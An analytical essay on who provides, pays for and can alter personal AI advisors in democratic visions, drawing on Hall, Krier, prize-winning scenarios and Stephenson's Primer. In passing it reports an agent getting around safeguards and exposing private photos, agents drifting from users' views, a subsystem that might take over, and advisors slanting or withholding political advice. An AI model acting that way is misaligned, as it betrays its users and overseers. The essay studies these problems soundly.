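# Who Provides and Controls the Personal AI Advisors in Imagined Democratic Futures

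## What a personal AI advisor is and who can change its advice

A personal AI advisor is an AI system that advises one person over time, knows that person's circumstances and may act for them. Writers who imagine democracy after advanced AI often give one to every citizen. The advisor reads council papers that citizens don't have time to read, explains what a new law would mean for their household, argues with the benefits office and, in some versions, casts a vote. Citizens would then learn much of what they know about politics through a single system, so whoever supplies it or can change its advice could influence their political views.

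### From explaining to voting

The political economist Andy Hall, in *Building Political Superintelligence*, compares AI with the printing press. The press made information cheap, he argues, while AI also makes it cheap to find, analyse and understand. He imagines an automated delegate for each citizen. In its most modest form, the delegate keeps its user informed by monitoring city council and school board meetings, flagging decisions that affect the user and tracking what elected representatives do between elections. It might also recommend how to vote, which is a larger role than it sounds because a user short of time may simply follow the recommendation.

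An advisor that negotiates has even more power, because it makes concessions on the user's behalf and she may never hear about most of them. Hall extends the idea from household bills to law-making, with agents that draft proposals, bargain over amendments and form coalitions. When he tried this by asking a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, they expanded a constitution of under 200 words to nearly 10,000 but got almost nothing of substance done.

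Filing claims and complaints has legal consequences. Hall's delegate would apply for benefits its user never got around to claiming, submit paperwork to government agencies and send public comments on proposed regulations. The last step is voting. Hall's closest real example is an AI system that JPMorgan is building to vote the shares in $7 trillion of client assets, and he presumes humans will still be involved. A user can check an advisor's explanation against a newspaper, but she has fewer chances to catch a mistake as the advisor moves on to filing and voting, and she cannot take back a vote.

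Companies already sell agents that do some of this work. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta describes a personal agent that fills out forms, negotiates, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something. OpenAI followed with Dots in the same month, September 2026. According to its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences. OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that a dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or start a refund request once the user approves. At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month could use Dots. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan on 2 December.

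Meta's own examples are domestic tasks like selling a car, lowering a bill and planning a dinner party. But an agent that can dispute an internet bill is close to being able to dispute a tax assessment, and people who let it handle their money will probably also ask it about politics.

### Loyalty, competence and obedience

Economists use the term principal-agent problem for the difficulty of relying on someone else to act for you. A principal hands a task to an agent because the agent has more time or skill. But the agent also has its own interests, and a principal who lacks the time or skill to do the task usually cannot check the work either. For example, someone selling a house sees the offer that her estate agent recommends, but not how hard the agent looked for a better one.

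Hall proposes AI delegates as a remedy for one case of this problem. Voters cannot watch their representatives closely, which leaves representatives free to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests or get lazy. A tireless AI delegate would watch them on the voter's behalf. But the voter then has a second agent to watch, and a company controls this one. In Hall's test, a user tells her agent to lodge a complaint against the company that built the model it runs on. The test shows whether the agent does what she asks or what the company would want.

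Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, approach the same worry by asking what kind of intermediary an AI agent is. They ask whether it represents one side, as a lawyer does, or acts as a go-between, as a matchmaker does. They also ask whose interests it advances and how far it determines what the parties can do. They see today's digital platforms as self-interested go-betweens that set the terms of the dealings they carry. They expect most early AI agents to be similar "platform agents", controlled by the company whose service the user is using. They want "agent advocates" instead, which the user controls and which work only for her.

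Loyalty, in this sense, means acting for the user's interests as the user sees them, even when the provider, a payer or the state would prefer otherwise. It differs from competence. Before Muse's launch, a Meta employee said that the agent had got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Meta had no obvious gain from this; the agent just worked badly. When Hall used AI to recommend votes on shareholder proposals, the recommendations matched those of professional advisors quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped them. An advisor with faults like these can do its user real harm without serving anyone else.

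Loyalty also differs from obedience. Suppose a tenant tells her advisor to sign the landlord's new agreement today, and the agreement gives up her right to repairs. A merely obedient advisor would sign it, while a loyal one would first point out the clause, then sign if she still wanted it to, because loyalty means serving her interests as she sees them, not overruling her. It also matters whose orders the advisor follows, because one that always obeys its provider will be disloyal to its user whenever the provider and the user want different things.

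An advisor can also become less loyal to its user without anyone intending it. Hall and his colleagues gave AI agents repetitive, grinding tasks and found that the agents more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Hall does not think the agents were conscious or rebelling, but he worries that an agent that starts out aligned with its user's views may not stay that way over months of work. A user can't easily tell from one bad answer whether the cause was a weak model, a drifting one or a provider with something to gain.

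### Seven points of control

An invented case helps to show where the provider, or somebody else, could influence the advice. Ruth lives in a county that will soon vote on a tax on data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI systems. The revenue would go to the county's schools and the local electricity grid. The operators have warned that they may build their next site elsewhere. Ruth's electricity bill has gone up, her son attends a county school, and her brother is an electrician who works on data-centre construction. The company that provides her AI advisor depends on data centres. She asks the advisor how she should vote. An honest answer would have to weigh conflicting considerations, which makes it easy to slant.

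The first point of control is training, which usually belongs to the developer, the organisation that trains the underlying model. The developer usually also controls the model specification, its written rules for how the model should behave and whose instructions take priority. Hall regards the published versions of these rules as serious intellectual work but also as memos from enlightened leaders, because the company writes, interprets and enforces them and can rewrite them at any time. In Ruth's case, the developer could train the model to treat the danger of driving away investment as established and the benefit to schools as speculative, and every sentence she reads might still be defensible. The developer can also replace the model. *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new default model and let paying users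 keep the old one for a limited time. If Ruth asks in April and again in June, she may be consulting two different models under the same name.

The provider is the organisation that offers the advisor to the citizen. Sometimes it is also the developer, but a bank, a union or a county government can rent a model and add standing instructions, which users normally never see. OpenAI sells businesses a product called Presence on roughly these terms. The business sets limits on the agent's actions, including which ones need approval and when a member of staff steps in. If the county provided Ruth's advisor, a single instruction to answer questions about ballot measures from the official summary would look neutral, even though the county wrote the summary and wants the revenue.

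The host, generally the provider or a cloud company it pays to run the computers, also decides which model handles a question and how much computing power to spend on it. OpenAI now sends different Dots tasks to different models, some far cheaper to run than others. Forlini reports the company's figure that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. Users may not be worse off, since OpenAI also says its newer models do better on demanding work. But the host could pass Ruth's question to a model that skims the operators' two-page leaflet and never opens the long fiscal analysis, and the reply would sound just as confident.

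An agent does not have to be hosted by its developer. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, it described organisations running agents inside their own clouds while OpenAI supplies the models. Kapoor and colleagues want something similar for individuals, with agents running on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Meta has promised a version of Muse that encrypts the agent's whole virtual computer with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot access the data inside. That would substantially improve privacy, but Meta could still change the agent's advice because it would still train the model.

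Users have more settings for memory than for any other point of control. People can tell Muse to forget particular things, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users turn memory on or off. But the provider usually stores the memories and builds the software that selects which ones are relevant to a question. Slanting that selection may be the hardest way to notice of changing Ruth's answer. If her advisor brings up her brother's job and leaves out her son's school, it has told her nothing false, and it will seem to know her well. Memory also makes an advisor harder to leave. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent with years of knowledge about someone gives much better service than a new one could, so a user who is suspicious of her advisor may stay with it anyway.

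AI companies share control of advisors with newspapers, banks, shops and government offices, which can decide whether an advisor gets into their systems at all. OpenAI, in *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, warns users that what the assistant can do with an outside service depends partly on the company that runs the service. Access can also affect the political advice people get. Hall reports that AI models in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read plenty of material on the party's website and very little from established newspapers or other parties. This could have happened without anyone intending it. In Ruth's county, the operators could put their economic study online for any machine to read, while the local paper that investigated their water use keeps AI systems out. Her advisor would then give her a fair summary of the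 documents it could read, but those documents would be one-sided.

Payment gives less direct control over the advice. The user, advertisers, an employer or the state may pay, and whoever does has some influence over the provider. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions for people who want more, and that Meta says it contains no advertising. If a data-centre operator instead subsidised Ruth's advisor, it could influence the advice without giving any instructions, because the provider would know which sort of answer might lose it the contract. Payment processors also matter once an advisor can spend money, because one could decline the transaction if Ruth decided to donate to the campaign for the tax.

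Finally, the provider can normally switch the service off, entirely or for one subject, and so can any cloud company it depends on. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* directs users to an article on the campaigning, lobbying and election-related activities that OpenAI prohibits. There can be good reasons for such rules, but a provider could also stop answering questions about the data-centre tax in the week before the vote and describe this as caution. Ruth would see the refusal, but not whether people in other counties, voting on other taxes, were still getting answers, or that the refusal helped the side with more money for leaflets.

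The user has some controls too. Muse shows people a full record of what it has done and plans to do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. These protections are useful, but they mostly govern actions. Ruth can stop her advisor from sending an email because it asks her first. It doesn't ask before giving her a slanted explanation, and a list of the pages it opened will not show her which arguments it left out.

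With Muse and Dots, one company trains the model, offers the agent, arranges the hosting, keeps the memory, sets the price and can end the service. The four main proposals for who should provide advisors would each deal with that concentration of control differently. Supporters of competition would leave provision to rival companies and count on users to abandon an advisor that serves them badly. Supporters of a legal duty of loyalty would let companies keep control but impose a fiduciary duty, which would require them to put users' interests before their own, as lawyers and trustees must for the people they serve. Supporters of public provision would have the state run, pay for or guarantee the advisors, so that no citizen had to depend on what a company chose to offer. Supporters of user ownership would have citizens control their advisors, alone or in groups, using open-weight models,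 which anyone can download and run.

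## What imagined AI democracies say about who runs the advisor

All four proposals start from the worry that whoever controls the advisor could misuse it. People who imagine a whole society with AI advisors tend to start instead from what a good advisor could do for its user. Some of them tacitly assume that the advisor will be loyal, but others clearly don't. Five questions about each vision help tell them apart: who supplies the advisor, who pays for it, who can alter it, what keeps it loyal, and whether everyone gets an equally good one.

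### Advisors in prize-winning worlds

Some of the most detailed pictures come from a 2022 contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible and hopeful accounts of the year 2045. According to its *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Entrants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, had existed for at least five years by 2045.

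"Computing Counsel", one of the third-place winners, centres on personal advisors. One of its three authors, a machine-learning expert who goes by Mark L., explained it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World*. The advisors start out as advertising filters. When someone wants trousers, her filter anonymously queries other people's filters about how their purchases turned out, then estimates how likely she is to be satisfied. People stop seeing advertisements, so the web that advertising paid for collapses. In its place, an AI gathers whatever the user wants to know and writes a page just for them. By 2045 everyone has AI advisors, and Mark L. insists that the human is "still at the helm".

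The podcast's host, Guillaume Riesen, asked how people reading a page written only for them could know the filter had got the details right when they had nothing to compare it to. Mark L. replied that he had not specifically tried to address this. Ideally, he said, the system would contain competing incentives, so that some part of it had a reason to notice and report mistakes. Each advisor in his world is a "parliament" of subsystems that compete for control, an idea he took partly from the clusters of cells in birds' brains. The advisors also watch each other. If one starts grabbing resources it doesn't need, the others notice and punish it, and because each advisor knows this, it behaves properly from the start. He admitted that he had no good answer to the problem of one subsystem getting slightly smarter than the rest and taking over.

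This arrangement might catch an AI that has gone wrong on its own, but it would protect much less against a provider. If Ruth's advisors and everyone else's in her county ran on one company's model, and the company made that model more pessimistic about data-centre taxes, all the advisors would shift together and none would stand out from the others. Mark L. doesn't say who makes the advisors, who can update them, or who pays for them once the advertising money has gone.

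The omission is strange because Mark L. thinks hard about corporate power elsewhere in his imagined world. Big companies there lobby for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because each expects to gain more in sales than it contributes. Small firms with better products then take the customers, helped by advisors that can tell which products are good. Mark L. says this outcome depends on several corporations competing, and that a single dominant one would end it. But a dominant maker of advisors would be at least as dangerous, since it could influence which products they recommended.

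His advisors also have aims that their users may not share. They steer people towards unusual hobbies and experiences because society has come to value variety. Some users might welcome this, but others might just want to play football like their friends. Mark L. gives a gentler example, in which an advisor asks the AI mixing someone's perfect drink to add some nutrients and tells the drinker, who shrugs and agrees. This is compatible with loyalty because the drinker knows about the change and can refuse it. Steering people's hobbies for the sake of society is harder to defend as loyal unless they know about it too.

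Loyal advisors can also harm other people. In another of his examples, a man eats garlic at lunch. Each of his friends' advisors predicts a small chance of an unpleasant evening and suggests seeing someone else, so nobody wants to see him and he doesn't know why. Each advisor has served its own user reasonably well. Mark L. agreed with Riesen that this would be an insidious form of discrimination, but hoped that better advisors would take the rest of the man's personality into account.

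"Core Central", by contrast, describes the kind of system people would depend on. A team of seven from Cambridge wrote it and won second prize, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Two of the team, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, described their world in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*. A single AGI has branches for health, education, the economy and different continents, and smaller ones that deal with individuals. Burden and Shevlin compare it to an octopus, whose arms do much of their own thinking. Governments adopt the system because it is useful, and others join when they see the benefits. By 2045 the world's countries are about to vote on whether to merge.

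The team prefers one AGI to several because two very powerful systems with slightly different values could conflict even if both meant well. Ordinary chatbots would still exist. Riesen asked whether the branches felt any loyalty to the people they served when those people's interests differed, and was told that this was hard to answer. The system is trying to nudge the world towards unity and less inequality, and some of what it does may be unpopular at first.

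A citizen of that world could not count on her branch of the AI to take her side. If she wanted to campaign against merging her country with its neighbours, her branch would be part of a system that favours bringing countries together. The authors more or less admit that the system's long-term aims might come before loyalty to the citizen. They also acknowledge the danger of totalitarianism and hope that people and the AI would keep each other in check.

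"Cities of Orare" won first prize in a separate challenge run by the Foresight Institute, another non-profit interested in future technology. It relies much less on individual advisors and centres on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. AI helps to run the markets, which spread across Africa and then the world, and decision-making becomes more decentralised. Unlike a personal advisor, a market does not serve one particular user. Whoever chose the questions and decided which bets had won would hold part of the power to slant the forecasts, and a citizen might still want her own advisor to explain them.

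### Digital twins and delegates

Some academic proposals go further than the contest entries by letting the software vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a 2026 thesis, credits César Hidalgo with introducing the idea of augmented democracy in 2018. In this system, which falls between representative and direct democracy, software agents would let citizens take part more often, on more specific questions or with better information. In recent versions, the agent is a "digital twin", a model of one person's political preferences.

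Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tried to build simple versions by further training six existing language models, including ones from Meta, Google and OpenAI, on data about people's characteristics and their choices between pairs of policies. They compared the models' predictions with a cruder method that inferred people's views from their stated political orientation. They found that a random sample of citizens combined with the models' predictions estimated the whole population's preferences better than the sample alone.

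Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues describe a future system as a collection of agents, each "controlled by its own human". That wording assumes each agent is loyal to its human. In the experiment itself, the researchers chose and trained the models, and the companies had already decided how the underlying models would behave. The results measure accuracy, which is a form of competence rather than loyalty. A twin could predict its owner's views on most questions very well and still favor the developer on the few that affected the developer's business. The researchers do not claim to have solved this problem, and say their work "stops far short" of creating real twins for political representation.

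The thesis adds that once the twins interact with citizens or each other, the information entering the system can affect the twins and the collective result. Someone who never altered Ruth's twin directly could therefore influence its vote by shaping what it read.

In *One Person, One Bot* (2025), Liat Lavi proposes giving each citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, so that large populations could return to direct democracy. Each agent would remain under its owner's control. Lavi doesn't expect this to happen on its own, and her most pressing worry is that the people who could set up such a system would lose power under it.

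### Agents with more than one master

Two essayists who address loyalty more directly reach rather different conclusions. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, begins with the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a deal that left both better off, without the government having to ban anything. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them usually costs too much. Krier thinks AI agents could make these costs very small.

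For example, a family with an asthmatic child could have an agent that sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street. A delivery company's agent would work out whether to pay the family and their neighbours or take another route. If a woman nearby went into labour, the agents would drop the price at once to let her through. Krier would keep money out of some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, and give each person an equal vote on them. Thousands of residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and bargain with a factory as a group.

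He describes the personal agent as "a fiduciary extension of yourself", and later says it would be loyal to no single master. He pictures the rules as Russian dolls. The law is the outermost, so an agent could not help its user commit fraud. The provider's rules come next, and a provider would be entitled to refuse subjects it thought would harm its brand. The user is at the centre. She could shape the agent within those limits, and would have complete privacy and control over what it had learned about her.

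Under this scheme the provider's rules override the user's wishes. If Ruth wanted help writing a leaflet against the data-centre operators and her provider thought the subject too controversial, the agent could refuse, and Krier would regard that as the provider's right. He relies mainly on competition to restrain providers, with vouchers or a guaranteed basic agent for people who might otherwise go without. He also concedes that the hardest part is designing an agent aligned to its user and showing that it is.

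People often demand much more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it. He also leaves open whether a loyal agent should correct for this when it bargains or represent its user's preferences as they are. An agent built only for efficiency would correct for it, but a loyal one would probably have to tell her about it and let her choose, since she may have good reasons to value her own street more than a buyer does.

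Krier is more optimistic about equal access to the technology than about inequality of money. He says a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But he also says that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs the cash, and no agent can remove that need by bargaining. The phone comparison is also imperfect, because agents in a negotiation compete against each other and phones usually don't. Even a small difference in the agents' skill could therefore matter.

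Hall considers control by AI companies a basic defect of today's agents. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he says that we don't own them and contrasts them with printed books, which nobody can alter remotely once they are sold. He proposes a duty like a fiduciary's, along with technical checks that would let people detect when an agent had followed the company's instructions over the user's. Hall's fiduciary duty is an obligation that somebody would have to enforce, whereas Krier uses the word "fiduciary" mostly to describe what the agent would be like.

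Even if every delegate were faithful, all of them would run on infrastructure owned by a few private companies, so he also wants binding limits on what those companies can do. He notes that people differ in how much and how well they use AI. Research by Anthropic suggests that experienced users are better at getting what they want from it, so identical advisors might not help everyone equally.

The table compares the four visions that have the most to say about how an advisor would work.

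| Vision | Who supplies it? | Who pays? | Who can alter it? | What keeps it loyal? | Are all advisors equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing Counsel | No answer | No answer | No answer, though an advisor may replace its own faulty parts | Competing subsystems, and advisors that watch each other | Everyone has advisors, but their quality is unclear |
| Core Central | One worldwide system that governments adopt | Presumably governments | Unclear, though the central core directs the branches | Hoped-for checks between people and the AI; the system's wider aims may come first | One system serves everyone and aims to reduce inequality |
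| Krier | Competing companies | Users, with public or charitable help | The provider, within the law; the user, within the provider's terms | Mainly competition | A guaranteed minimum, though differences in wealth remain |
| Hall | AI companies, at present | No answer | The company, at any time | A proposed duty to the user, with technical checks | Not at present, because use and skill vary |

### Whose good faith the authors assume

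"Computing Counsel" comes closest to deserving the charge of quiet assumption, but Mark L. does not assume that AI will naturally be safe. His timeline includes an early attempt to control AI systems by giving them a "death drive", an urge to destroy themselves that people have to keep countering, so that a system that escaped control would shut itself down. The scheme goes badly, partly because a system can mistake similar systems for part of itself and destroy them too. People later feel terrible about having treated the AIs this way, and Mark L. repeatedly warned listeners not to try it.

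He worries about what an AI might do if it stopped following its makers' intentions, but says much less about an AI that follows them perfectly when the makers want something its user doesn't. He assumes the makers act in good faith. Readers can easily miss this assumption because the story is full of misbehaving machines.

Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues make a related assumption when they define each agent as under its human's control, but they don't present their experiment as a working political system. Krier thinks a company will serve its users because they can leave, so he doesn't ask readers to trust its motives, and he openly gives it some power to refuse them. This prediction about markets could be wrong, but it isn't a hidden premise. It may matter that he leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would compete to supply these agents, though he writes in a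 personal capacity. The charge applies least to Lavi and Hall, since both treat the people who hold power as a central obstacle.

### Who would agree to set it up

Lavi's paradox applies to every vision in which citizens gain real power. A government would weaken its politicians by giving each citizen a voting delegate, and a company would lose some control over its product by giving up the ability to alter its agents. Lavi replies with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a bet can be worth making if the prize is large enough, even when the chance of winning is small. She also hints that open-source software could be a way forward.

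An argument of that kind may be a good reason for researchers and citizens to work on the idea, but not for a minister to give up her seat. Open-source software would help with part of the problem, because people could build advisors without a large company's permission. But even an excellent advisor built by a community could vote only if the electoral authorities agreed to count its ballot.

The paradox is also weaker for advisors that only explain and negotiate. Meta and OpenAI already supply personal agents because they expect to benefit, and an agent that summarises council papers wouldn't reduce either company's power. However, companies have less reason to supply advisors that they cannot influence.

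Krier discusses a similar problem, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Rulers can't credibly promise not to exploit their power tomorrow, because nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. He hopes agents would help by auditing governments automatically and by making deals public, so that bribery and expropriation became easier to see. This would probably make abuses riskier for rulers. But governments would have to let the agents audit them, and the most corrupt governments would be the least willing.

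Hall suggests that AI companies might bind themselves to avoid harsher action by governments, to gain an advantage over competitors, or because enough of the public demanded it. He thinks none of these pressures is strong enough now. Governments may not follow through on their threats, customers and investors may not reward restraint, and people who tell pollsters they are concerned may never organise.

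Hall suggests that a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its plans, provided that its competitors did the same. Arms control agreements work in a similar way. He also imagines a constitutional convention where companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding rules. The conditional promise is more practical, since a company could make it without first giving anything up. But one confident competitor could refuse to join, which would release all the others from their promises. Hall would try to persuade such a company with the prospect of a better reputation, which might work better on one that sells to the public than on one that sells mainly to governments.

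### Why hopeful scenarios leave control out

The contest's rules partly explain why entrants wrote so little about who runs the advisor. The Future of Life Institute told them that their world must not be dystopian and that its future should look bright. It asked for a timeline with at least two events for each year from 2022 to 2045, two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in someone's life, and answers of under 250 words to a set of questions. This left little space to explain who owned an advisor. A character in a story about an ordinary day also wouldn't explain who could update her advisor, just as she wouldn't explain who owned the water company.

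The organisers also wanted to encourage positive visions of the future. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, from the Future of Life Institute, says that there are too few of these and many warnings of dystopia. The institute's 2023 summary of the "Computing Counsel" episode describes the world's conflicts as messy but says that they generally end up enriching people's lives. An entrant could have included a scandal over who controlled the advisors and still met the rules, provided that things turned out well, but this would have been risky in a contest that rewarded hopeful visions.

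Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, though. "Computing Counsel" includes television so absorbing that viewers can't look away, a movement of ascetics who use technology to remove their sexual desires, and tethers that lift spaceships. Mark L. said he wrote the two short stories first, and then he and a teammate worked out a timeline leading up to them. Someone who starts with a world where the advisors already work well will naturally ask which inventions led there. The contracts and laws that made the advisors trustworthy are easier to forget, because nobody in that world has any reason to argue about them.

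Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers spent months on *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios that the Foresight Institute published in 2025 after expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. In the first, "Tool AI", powerful systems assist people but have little freedom to act by themselves. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this scenario, at least for the near term. The second, "d/acc", follows a decentralised and democratic approach to technology that puts defence first. A Tool AI advisor would be better suited to explaining a ballot measure than to casting a vote, while decentralisation fits more easily with advisors that citizens run themselves.

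The "Tool AI" scenario also addresses ownership, through national and regional funds that hold shares in AI infrastructure and pay dividends to citizens. This would spread the profits, but a dividend doesn't give anyone a say in what their advisor tells them. It could even make the advice harder to judge. If Ruth's county held shares in the data centres it was proposing to tax, she and the county would each have a small financial interest in the tax failing.

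## Who owns the tutor or advisor in fiction

Novelists have more reason than policy writers to say who owns a machine, because a dispute over who commissioned, stole or paid for it creates the conflict a plot needs. One of the best-known fictional precursors of the personal AI advisor is a talking book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995), and much of the story is about who holds a copy and who pays to run it.

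### The man who orders the Primer

The novel takes place around Shanghai, in a future where people belong to tribes based on shared culture instead of territory. The neo-Victorians are the most powerful, because they control the network that supplies raw molecules to the machines that make food, clothes and nearly everything else. Lord Finkle-McGraw, a neo-Victorian magnate, asks the engineer John Hackworth to build the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer for his granddaughter Elizabeth. The Primer is an interactive book that tells stories, teaches and adapts to its reader as she grows up. Stephenson (2025), in *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, says any present-day reader will recognise it as an AI system.

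Finkle-McGraw built his own fortune, then used it to make life easy for his children, who never developed the traits that had made him successful. He expects them to raise Elizabeth the same way but can't interfere openly, so he commissions the Primer, an educational book her parents can hardly object to. His main instruction to Hackworth, which Matuschak quotes in *The Primer’s goal is to produce creative, subversive youth*, is to "ponder the meaning of the word subversive".

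Nell, who benefits most from the Primer, has a copy only by chance. Hackworth secretly makes a second copy for his own daughter, Fiona, on a black-market engineer's equipment, but a gang of boys mugs him and takes it. One of them, Harv, gives it to Nell, his four-year-old sister, who lives in a slum with their neglectful mother and a series of the mother's abusive boyfriends. A judge who investigates the theft lets Nell keep the book out of kindness, and Fiona later gets another copy.

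The Primer also costs money to run, because paid actors perform its characters live over a network. Readers disagree about whether Finkle-McGraw knows he is paying for Nell's copy. A reviewer on Worlds Without End's *The Diamond Age* page complains that he pays for her performer without realising it. In *A Caring Rebellion*, a master's thesis on the novel, Coté (2021) writes that he funds the copy to see how his experiment turns out. Both accounts could be right if he found out partway through. In either case, Nell's education depends on a stranger who has promised her nothing. He could stop paying if he noticed the bills or lost interest.

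This is already more than "Computing Counsel" or most of the other hopeful scenarios say about who pays for the advisor. But the novel doesn't offer patronage as a model for a whole society. In an interview with Mosteller (2019), in *Neal Stephenson*, Stephenson guessed that real Primers were slow to arrive mainly because few people were asking for them, and that many schools felt let down by earlier educational technology. A patron can ignore weak demand, but he will probably buy the device for a child he already cares about.

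### Loyalty that nobody ordered

Miranda, an actress, performs most of the characters in Nell's copy. It starts as a job, but she gradually becomes something like a mother to Nell, though the two have never met. Coté writes that Miranda sacrifices her career to raise the girl through the book. Stephenson seems to regard this care as central to the invention. *A tip from Neal Stephenson* (Willison, 2024) quotes his reply to a reader who wanted to build a real Primer: "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them."

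Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, thinks Miranda matters much less than Coté suggests. Matuschak (2024), in *Exorcising us of the Primer*, points out that she reads from a script and cannot see Nell's responses. The machine writes the script to shape Nell, and a warm voice doesn't change that purpose. In Coté's account, Miranda interprets each scene and Nell's questions help steer the story.

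In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, Miranda, the actor who voices Nell's Primer, can make Nell feel loved, which may be why Nell keeps going when the lessons get hard. But Miranda has little say in what the lessons are for, and the people who control the Primer have aims of their own. Finkle-McGraw pays for her performance, but her devotion to Nell is her own. When she eventually sets off to find Nell and disappears, neither Nell nor Finkle-McGraw has any way to replace her.

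Matuschak's more serious complaint is that nobody tells Nell what the Primer is meant to turn her into. He calls this immoral and self-defeating, since a girl who spends her childhood solving a book's puzzles is unlikely to become an independent thinker. Coté's reading of the later chapters suggests that Nell does become one, because she works out that neo-Victorian society runs rather like a computer program and then chooses to leave it. Near the end of the Primer she meets an enormous computer called Wizard 0.2, which appears to think for itself, although a king makes all its decisions. The Primer has taught her to look for the person behind a machine, even though nobody tells her the Primer's own purpose.

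A tutor has to choose some aims for a four-year-old because she cannot choose them all herself, but that reason doesn't apply when the user is an adult. If Ruth's advisor had a hidden goal of making her more rebellious, it would be disloyal to her even if she later enjoyed being a rebel.

Whether the other two girls' Primers succeeded depends on whose aims count. Stephenson describes these Primers as a sort of fizzle, because both girls lose interest. But in the novel Elizabeth runs away from her wealthy family to join a secretive group, and Finkle-McGraw, who had asked for subversion, says he is satisfied. Her parents presumably saw it differently. Elizabeth's childhood might have been different depending on whether her Primer was loyal to the patron, to her parents or to her.

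Stephenson now worries about tutors owned by AI companies. He wants students to learn resilience, which comes from trying difficult things and sometimes failing. AI companies raise money by showing that their products solve problems, so their tools treat failure as a malfunction. He sees no reason in principle why AI could not teach self-reliance. But Finkle-McGraw could pay for a book that made his granddaughter struggle, and a company that has to keep its subscribers might find such a tutor harder to sell.

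### Cheap copies for the orphans

The novel's fullest treatment of inequality begins when a court orders Hackworth, as part of his punishment, to make Primers for a large group of orphaned Chinese girls. There is no money for actors, so he gives these copies machine-generated voices and removes the tailoring to each child. The judge finds the voice a bit dull. A machine then produces the books by the dozen.

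Hackworth also offers to make the content more suitable for Chinese readers, and he uses these changes to hide a trick of his own. Stephenson writes that he does so almost without thinking. The orphans' books are linked to Nell's, and the girls grow up revering her. They become the Mouse Army, which fights for her and accepts her as its leader. Coté quotes the critic Greta Aiyu Niu, who puts their number at 333,000.

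The judge could hear that the voice was worse, but he had no similar way of noticing that the books would teach the girls to follow someone else, because Hackworth had described his changes as a courtesy to their culture. Anyone who compares advisors for rich and poor citizens could make the same mistake by measuring how clever each advisor is without asking whom it serves. Mass production also made the trick more powerful, since one engineer influenced every orphan at once by changing one program.

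Niu argues that this part of the book resembles British imperial rule, with a white girl rising to power on the devotion of a nameless Asian crowd. She compares the orphans to the factory workers who assemble electronics and seldom share in the benefits. Coté largely agrees. The objection is hard to answer because the novel gives the orphans hardly any wishes of their own.

Meryl Alper, another critic whom Coté quotes, calls the orphans' situation "pseudo-emancipation" because they have the device but no adult who reads with them or cares how they get on. The novel doesn't show how much the missing adult matters, since Nell has Miranda, a protective brother and a personalised book, and any of these might explain why she does better than the orphans. Fiona and Elizabeth also have the full version, but they put it aside.

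The book also depicts a dispute over technology that people can run for themselves. Some characters are developing the Seed, which would let anyone make goods without the neo-Victorians' supply network. The authorities try to suppress it because they fear it would spread dangerous weapons. Some people today make a similar argument against releasing powerful open-weight models. In both disputes, those who warn of the danger may be right and may also profit from keeping control.

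### Who pays for reliable information

In *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019), Stephenson returns to the idea of paying a person to mediate between the user and the machine. The novel's internet is so full of falsehoods that some Americans still believe, years after a hoax, that a nuclear weapon destroyed Moab, Utah. Wealthy people hire human editors to filter what reaches them, and many people who can't afford an editor live in a separate reality. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Neal Stephenson Says Social Media Is Close To A 'Doomsday Machine'*, Stephenson says companies keep humans out of these systems because humans don't scale, and systems that don't scale can't make huge amounts of money.

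*Fall* is clear about payment and the inequality that follows from it, but says much less about how a customer would notice if her editor began to slant the news, or what would happen if somebody else offered to pay the editor more. The inequality also depends on the cost of human labour. An AI system can filter the news for millions of people cheaply, and Meta already gives Muse away for most uses. Rich and poor might then both have editors, and the important differences would be how good the editors were and whom they worked for.

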